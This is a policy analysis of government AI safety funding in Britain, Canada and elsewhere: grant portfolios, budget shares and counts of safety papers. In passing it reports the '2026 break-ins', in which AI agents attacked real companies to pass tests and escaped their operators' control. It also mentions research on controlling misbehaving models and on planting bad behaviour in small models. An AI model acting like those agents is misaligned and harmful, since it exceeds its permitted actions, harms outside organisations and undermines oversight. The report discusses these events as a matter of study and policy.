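Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields have developed for rare events and that AI evaluators seldom use, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. One well-known tool is importance sampling, in which the tester tries dangerous cases far more often than they normally occur and then corrects for the difference. If one request in 10,000 is of a risky kind and the model fails on 1% of those, its overall failure rate is one in a million. Twenty thousand ordinary tests would include about two risky requests and almost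 certainly no failure. If the tester makes half of the 20,000 requests risky, the model should fail about 100 times. The tester can then multiply the 1% failure rate by the one-in-10,000 frequency to get the overall rate.

The method requires the tester to know which requests are risky and how common they are in real use. It makes known dangers measurable but does little to uncover kinds of failure that nobody has imagined.

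Other grants fund research that is further from any product. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember about its users, since its developer can make it forget. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method that should have more predictable results.

About a fifth of the fund, £5.6 million, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers matter in case the dominant methods stop working as models grow. That is a good reason for a company to fund ideas unlike its own, but OpenAI's contribution also means that the UK institute runs the fund partly with money from a developer whose models it tests. Bengio's position is awkward too, because he sits on the fund's advisory board and his organisation applied to the fund. Neither the institute nor the government explained in their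 announcements how the fund had handled that application.

The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute had said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### Canada starts with harms people already know

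In February 2025 Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who direct CIFAR's safety programme, said it would first fund research on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The programme would not initially focus on the possibility that an AI far more intelligent than humans might threaten humanity's survival.

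Their reasoning was largely about adoption. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Régis said. A programme that wants people to adopt AI has good reason to start with the harms users worry about.

The directors also excluded research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects to save resources and keep the programme focused on safety, not because they had found these effects harmless. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* noted that the international review the directors were using as a guide lists environmental damage among AI's potential risks.

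The first ten grants, of C$100,000 each, followed in June. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, sorts them into three themes:

- **Misinformation (two projects).** One team is building a tool to detect foreign interference, which civil society groups will use. Another is protecting the databases of facts behind search engines and chatbots from false entries.
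- **Trustworthy models (four projects).** These include Bengio's monitor, an automated way to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and methods for stopping image generators from reproducing private data.
- **Safety in real use (four projects).** Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing protections for chemistry laboratories that run themselves, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Others are working on robots, self-driving cars, programming assistants and agents that must obey written rules.

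In November 2025 CIFAR added two larger networks, each with C$700,000 over two years. One deals with synthetic evidence in courts. A party to a case can now fabricate a convincing video cheaply, and a court can't always afford an expert to examine it. The network plans a free tool for judges, lawyers and people who represent themselves. Maura Grossman, one of the network's directors, says in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) that the tool must detect when its result is uncertain. A wrong result presented with confidence could send someone to prison.

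The other network studies Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Models trained on standard English often misclassify it as offensive, so an automated moderator might delete a harmless post. The researchers, who work in Canada and Nigeria, plan to produce the first tests of bias and safety for the language. A Canadian government agency for international development research is sharing the cost.

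The eight projects that CIFAR announced in March 2026 are mostly about society. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists work on Indigenous communities' control of AI, on certifying AI for professional jobs, and on whether a chatbot's apparent empathy leads patients to trust it too much. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are testing whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change political opinions more than a single one does, a question that Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments had left open.

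Canada soon funded research on extreme risks as well. In its founding description of the programme, CIFAR promised to address "both short- and long-term risks", and in July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for the Alignment Project. The money paid for the first year of four Canadian projects, at C$165,000 each. One is Jiang's. In another, Linglong Kong is studying whether retraining a model after release can reliably remove bad behaviour. If it can't, developers will need stronger safeguards before release. Of the other two, one applies game theory to groups of AI agents and the other uses simulated physics data to study how models learn.

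By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had funded 24 safety projects. Six deal with misinformation, fabricated evidence or political persuasion. None of the 24 descriptions mentions biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, although *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists preventing cyberattacks among the programme's aims. The most likely explanation is that the National Research Council's half of the institute's research covers those subjects.

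CIFAR lists six awards for 2024 under the same small-grant scheme. Three were for better image generation, faster language-model algorithms and the design of cleaner fuel production. The other three, on auditing, fairness and cultural awareness, would count as safety research under the broad definition. All ten of the 2025 awards were about safety because the new institute funded them, so the change reflects the funder's priorities more than what Canadian researchers wanted to study.

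### The United States, the EU and Asia

The US centre has the narrowest list. Its 2025 mandate names cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the comparison of American models with those of adversaries. Its published work fits this mandate. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, measuring how easily an attacker could hijack them and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. In July 2026 the centre and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it performed worse than the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

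American interest in safety research was wider than the centre's mandate. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the British launch, in an action plan asking agencies to support research on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

Regulation determines most of the EU's choices about which risks to study. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on those risks and on wider effects on society. Bias and privacy have a smaller place in the AI Office's testing, but other parts of the Act and data protection law deal with them.

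Japan's institute published a guide to evaluation in September 2024 that covers harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. A company would ask about these before using a model, which suits an institute whose job is to help businesses follow guidelines. The guide has no separate heading for loss of control.

Singapore has worked on gaps that matter to its region, such as cultural bias. In late 2024, its digital regulator organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for this bias, partly in their own languages. Singapore also hosted the researchers who wrote a 2025 statement of global safety priorities, which include keeping control of very powerful systems.

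China's position is harder to determine because its clearest public documents are frameworks rather than lists of grants. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and AI help with weapons, as well as harmful content and social effects. It shows that Chinese officials recognise these risks, but not how much research on them they fund.

### Who sets the agenda

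The differences between programmes reflect who chooses the risks to study. Security officials think about attackers and worst cases, and they favour subjects where their secret knowledge helps. The US centre and much of the UK institute take this approach.

Research funders announce a broad theme, let academics propose projects and ask other academics to judge them. For Britain's systemic grants, two public research funders led the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the proposals to 82, an expert panel scored those, and the institute made the final selection. The chosen projects covered subjects as varied as wearable devices, trade unions and the philosophy of hard choices.

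Regulators need categories that companies can be required to assess and officials can check. The EU's four risks and Japan's list of things to test before using a model both come from this need.

The UK institute's work gives this explanation some support, though limited, because its own teams and its grants had different portfolios in the same year. The call for systemic grants had asked for research on society from the start, and it opened in October 2024, before the institute became a security body. That theme might have produced much the same projects whoever had judged them.

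Existing expertise also influenced which risks were studied. Most of Canada's 2025 grants went to teams led by scientists who already held CIFAR chairs, and these teams proposed work they already knew how to do. A grant of C$100,000 can support one or two young researchers, but not a cyber range or a secure biology laboratory.

Individual scientists can also have a large influence in such a small field. Bengio leads the international review that guides CIFAR's priorities, holds a CIFAR grant, advises the Alignment Project and founded an organisation that the project funds. He is among the most cited scientists in the world and an obvious choice for each role. Still, if he misjudges which risks matter, the error could affect several programmes.

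### Should extreme risks or present harms come first?

People who put extreme risks first start from the size of the possible loss. The benefit of research can be written as

$$\text{expected benefit} = \Delta p \times D$$

where $D$ is the damage a disaster would do and $\Delta p$ is the amount by which research lowers its probability. Suppose that £10 million of research reduces the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 100,000. It then saves ten lives on average, or one for each £1 million, which is cheaper than many road safety schemes that governments accept. There may also be no second chance after a catastrophe, and the research could take years, so waiting for proof is dangerous.

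The calculation depends on $\Delta p$, which nobody has measured. If it is one in ten million, each life saved costs £100 million. Supporters of almost any spending can make it look worthwhile by multiplying an enormous loss by a probability they chose themselves. The size of a danger also does not show whether a particular grant will reduce it.

Capability evaluations give some evidence about which dangers are closer, but they do not show how likely a disaster is. They are therefore a better reason to fund more measurement than to spend large sums on any single method of prevention.

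The argument for studying present harms is that researchers know they exist and can test whether a remedy works. The Pidgin network can count how often a model wrongly calls a message offensive, change the model and count again. Researchers can't test remedies for human extinction this way. Silva and other critics of the narrow definition also stress that the people who suffer present harms often have little influence over the companies responsible. If a state studies only future disasters, these people in effect have to wait for help.

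Defenders of the extreme-risk agenda reply that people harmed by AI today can already complain, seek damages in court and turn to regulators, whereas nobody can sue over a pandemic that has not happened. They also doubt that work on today's failures will be enough later. The UK institute gives this as a reason for the Alignment Project, warning that methods that work on current models may fail as systems become more capable.

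The first part of that reply is true only where courts and regulators can do the technical work. Canada's network on synthetic evidence exists because many courts cannot do it. In Britain, the programmes left to deal with bias had no research team comparable to the institute's.

The second part is stronger, but the break-ins of 2026 complicate it. An agent that attacks a real company to pass a test has escaped its operators' control in a small way, and it has also already harmed someone. Some research is useful to both sides. Jiang's statistics would work for a chatbot that rarely insults a patient as well as for one that rarely explains how to make a poison.

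In choosing which risks to study, a sensible government would consider who else can do the work more than which harm sounds worse. Only a state can safely test a model's knowledge of nerve agents against secret information, but a university can study dialect bias with public data and a modest grant. This supports the UK institute's concentration on security, though a government that leaves the other subjects to universities should still fund that research.

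### Subjects with few funders

Some risks, such as AI's environmental impact, fall outside both agendas. Canada's programme excluded environmental impact, and it is not among the UK institute's six areas. Energy ministries may study it as part of their ordinary work, but they are less likely to know how developers could train or run models with less power.

Another risk is the power that AI could give to a few companies or governments. Gebru and her colleagues complained that the 2023 pause letter ignored this risk, which was one of their main criticisms. None of Britain's 20 systemic grants or Canada's 24 projects focuses on it, although the Canadian work on Indigenous data and on democratic control of models is closely related. Ministers may find the subject uncomfortable because they want the same companies to invest in their countries and give their institutes access to models.

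Few projects study how to learn from accidents. Aviation became safer partly because independent investigators examined crashes and published what they found. After the break-ins of 2026, the developers and the UK institute largely investigated themselves, with some outside help. Only one of the same 44 British and Canadian projects is mainly about investigating AI incidents. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is leading it with a systemic safety grant of at most £200,000.

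## How large safety research is within AI research and public budgets

### Two counts of safety papers

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the broadest estimate of safety's share of AI research, at only about 2%. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a very large database of academic work, and found about 45,000 published between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312%, with an especially big jump in 2023.

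Growth of 312% means 4.12 times as many papers, or about 33% more each year. The share stayed small because it started small and the rest of AI research was growing too:

$$s_1 = s_0 \times \frac{g_S}{g_A}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are safety's share of AI papers at the start and the end, $g_S$ is the factor by which safety papers multiplied, and $g_A$ is the factor for all AI papers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 AI papers concerned safety in the first year, and AI research then doubled. Safety would account for 4,120 of the 200,000 papers, so its share would rise from 1% to just over 2%. Nearly 97,000 of the 100,000 extra papers would be about other topics.

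ETO defines safety very broadly and warns that its model sometimes labels other papers as safety research. Because the share is only 2%, about half of the papers counted would be mistakes if the model mislabelled one in every 100 papers on other subjects. The count also leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

A later edition of ETO's almanac, covering 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors. That is 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. This total can't be compared with the earlier edition's 45,000 to measure growth, because the two periods share five years. The earlier edition also counted more articles with American authors (about 13,500, or 30% of its total), even though the later period replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have been a busier year. ETO probably changed its method or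 its data between editions.

A 2026 classification of 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, shows a much steeper rise. Safety papers went from 0.3% of the total in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers).

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of each paper and put it in one of four classes:

- frontier AI safety and misalignment
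- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

This definition is narrow because it counts only the first class as safety. Its boundary is also unclear, since it includes interpretability but not explainability, although the two subjects overlap and an abstract may use either word.

The model labelled only 0.3% of 2019 papers as safety research, so it can't have wrongly included more than that. If it made such mistakes at the same rate in later years, they would explain very little of the 8.3%. The rate may have risen, though, because authors now use words such as "alignment" and "safety" more freely in abstracts.

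The 2026 figure does not include NeurIPS, which meets in December. The three conferences had similar shares of safety papers in earlier years, so adding NeurIPS may not change the percentage much, but it will probably raise the number of safety papers well above 999.

| | ETO's count | Conference classification |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | AI articles worldwide with English titles and abstracts | Papers accepted by three conferences |
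| Period | 2018–2023 | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 |
| Definition of safety | Very broad | Narrow |
| Safety papers | About 45,000 | 2,328 |
| Share | About 2% | 4.2% over the whole period |

The shares of 2% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 do not show that safety's share quadrupled, because the counts use different definitions, different classifiers and, most importantly, different sets of papers. The difference in papers probably explains why the narrower definition gives the larger share. ETO's total includes AI research of every kind, such as a hospital's work on reading scans, whereas the three conferences mostly attract people who develop machine-learning methods. Safety has become a substantial subject among those specialists, but it is unknown whether it has grown as fast in AI research as a whole.

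### Did public money cause the growth?

Neither count is enough to answer this question. The conference share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, but Britain's systemic safety grants, Canada's first safety grants and the Alignment Project all date from 2025, so they can't have caused that increase.

Growth by country doesn't follow the size of safety programmes either. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's yearly count rose by 119% for Britain and 137% for Canada. It rose by 139% for Germany and by 177% for Australia, which announced its safety institute only in November 2025. The count rose by 66% for the United States, which had by far the most papers, and by 365% for China. These figures don't show that public funding fails, because the period ended before most of the new grants could have produced a paper. Governments were also already paying many of these researchers through university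 salaries and general grants.

In the conference classification, a full-text search found links to specialist safety organisations, training programmes or funders in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 that could be retrieved from 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the specialist organisations. Open Philanthropy, the private funder that also supported NSF's safety programme, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. No other philanthropic funder appeared in more than about 10.

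A funding acknowledgement shows who paid for research but doesn't show whether it would have happened without that money. Mila, one of Canada's three national institutes, led 46 of the papers under a generous method of assigning credit. Canada had funded research chairs there since 2017 without asking anyone to study safety, so some of this work may be an unplanned result of the original talent policy.

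Conference papers are also a poor record of what safety institutes do. Only 55 of the 2,328 papers were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and three were about biological risk. The UK institute publishes many of its results as reports and keeps others secret.

A funder could measure its effect by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The Alignment Project suits this comparison because its reviewers shortlisted 101 applications and about 60 received money. If the unsuccessful teams on the shortlist did much the same research with other funding, the grants added little.

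### Canada's 2% and Britain's 19%

*Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) reports C$50 million for the Canadian institute, about 2% of the whole strategy. The share was the same in the April 2024 package, so safety's share of Canada's AI spending had not grown in two years.

The strategy funds more than research, however. About C$1.7 billion of it is for computing power, regional programmes to help businesses adopt AI and a fund that will invest in Canadian technology companies. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, puts the commitments to the three national institutes and the safety institute at more than C$200 million. Safety's share of that total is at most a little under a quarter. Even this total includes C$130 million for turning research into businesses.

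The institute will use some of the C$50 million to evaluate models and monitor new risks rather than for research. But the strategy also pays for about 70 more research chairs, and some of the people who hold them may choose to study safety.

The British figures vary even more with the definition. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the items in the October package, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts their total at £621 million, a figure the government did not give. The items techUK listed after the Budget come to about £701 million.

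| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of £621 million | Share of £701 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute only | £120 million | 19% | 17% |
| Institute and cyber defence | £250 million | 40% | 36% |
| Institute and biosecurity | £285 million | 46% | 41% |
| Everything labelled as security | £415 million | 67% | 59% |

The first row is the best estimate of spending on AI safety research, because the other items mostly fund the use of AI for security. The new vulnerability centre will use AI tools to find weaknesses in important computer systems. The biosecurity lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

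Biosecurity arguably counts as safety research, because the same text gives AI's potential to help people do harm as one reason for the lab. A vaccine will reduce the damage if a model helps someone spread a disease, but it won't make the model safer or help anyone judge how dangerous the next one is.

Even the 19% is uncertain. A further £60 million is for buying research from British firms, which HM Treasury says covers AI security and assurance as well as health care. If all of it went to safety, the share would be 29%. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. If that money is additional to the £621 million and counts as safety spending, the institute's 19% would rise to 24%. The unit might fill part of the gap in accident research, though investigating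 incidents differs from studying how to prevent them.

A package of new money can also misrepresent the whole budget. By Civil Service World's figures, the institute received £240 million, or 12%, of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan in June 2025. The 2025 and 2026 sums together come to £360 million out of roughly £2.6 billion, or 14%.

The institute's £360 million can also be compared with public funding for AI research. DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026) says that UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder, will direct £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030. If the two sums don't overlap, the institute has about 18% of the combined total. The true figure is lower, because the research funder also supports AI through its other programmes. Still, in nearly all of these calculations, Britain's share is between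 about an eighth and a fifth, far above Canada's 2%.

Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the United States. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, counts US$5.86 billion of federal grants, contracts and similar agreements related to AI in 2024, but does not separate out safety. The US centre's $10 million and the $10.9 million awarded by NSF's safety programme are each equivalent to less than 0.2% of that sum. These two amounts understate federal spending on safety, because agencies also fund it through general programmes. The $5.86 billion total is also very broad. About 42% of the grant money came from the health department, which funds a great deal of medical research.

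### Public money beside private money

Investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is 14 times what the federal government awarded from 2013 to 2024, and about 49 times what it awarded in 2024 alone.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in research effort. Private investment also pays for data centres, sales staff and products, while the public figure covers only awards to outside recipients and leaves out what agencies spend on their own employees. European figures are no better for this purpose because they include contracts but not grants, which pay for most university research.

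The UK institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates frontier models (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). If its budget rises to £100 million a year, it will have about $134 million a year at the October 2026 exchange rate, which is as much as private investors put into American AI every four hours in 2025.

Testing a model costs much less than building one, so an institute does not need to match what companies spend. The more serious problem is that public bodies and companies hire from the same small group of people and buy the same chips. When investors put more money into AI, salaries rise and a fixed public budget pays for fewer researchers.

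Companies' spending on safety would be a more useful comparison than their total investment, but developers do not publish these figures in a consistent form, so a government can't tell how much safety work companies are leaving undone.

### Should a third of AI research money go to safety?

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their article in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

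They argued that safety research was urgent because companies were spending heavily to make systems more capable, and nobody knew how to make sure that very capable systems would do what people wanted. The break-ins of 2026 strengthen this argument, because the developers and the UK institute were still working out how to monitor agents when the agents attacked real organisations.

But why a third? The article does not derive the figure. A simple model shows what would have to be true for it to be right. Suppose that the benefit of AI research is

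$$B = S^a C^b$$

where $S$ is spending on safety and $C$ is all other spending on AI research. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are the percentages by which the benefit rises when each kind of spending rises by 1%. With a fixed total budget, the best share for safety is $a/(a+b)$. A third is therefore right if 1% more safety spending does half as much good as 1% more of everything else. A share of 2% is right only if it does one forty-ninth as much good.

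Nobody has measured either exponent, but 2% looks hard to defend for the field as a whole unless safety research is nearly useless or the dangers are very small. A single government's calculation is different because it should also consider what companies and other countries will fund.

The research the article recommends funding includes defences against AI-enabled biological attacks and cyberattacks. Britain's October package is already twice the target if its biosecurity and cyber items count, but falls well short if only funding for the institute counts.

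For Canada, a third of the C$2.3 billion would be about C$767 million, more than the strategy provides for computing power. Over five years, that would fund about 930 projects at a time at C$165,000 a year each, the amount Canada paid for each of its four Alignment Project grants. CIFAR had funded 24 safety projects in total by March 2026. It would make more sense to apply the target only to research. A third of the new chairs, for example, would be about 23 people.

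The Alignment Project offers some evidence on whether the field could use that much money well. Its 60 grants cost about £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted applications would have cost about £18 million more. Good projects probably went without money, but this one competition did not identify enough of them to absorb a budget many times larger. However, applicants knew how much was on offer, and a bigger, longer-lasting fund would attract people who did not think it worth applying to this one.

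Researchers can move into safety fairly quickly, as the growth in papers from outside the specialist organisations suggests, but experienced supervisors and evaluators take longer to train. Suddenly raising safety's share to a third would probably push up salaries and pay for weaker projects, whereas a gradual rise over several years would give universities time to train doctoral students. ETO found that safety articles received 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This suggests that the growth so far has not produced large numbers of ignored papers, although citations measure attention more than usefulness.

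Another objection is that some safety work also makes AI more capable, as training on human feedback did. Alignment training, the category closest to that work, accounts for 457 of the 2,328 conference papers, or about 20%. If public money pays for more of it, companies may use the results to release stronger systems sooner, so the dangers may grow along with the safeguards. A public test of hacking ability can have the same effect if developers train their models to do well on it.

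This is a good reason for governments to leave the most profitable methods to the companies, but not to avoid all such research, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product. Only nine of the conference papers are about controlling systems that may be trying to misbehave, and only five are about deliberately building small models that do. The true numbers are higher, because some of this work appears in reports and at workshops. But Delaney and colleagues also found few company papers on small misbehaving models, so a grant for that subject is unlikely to pay for something a developer was going to do anyway.
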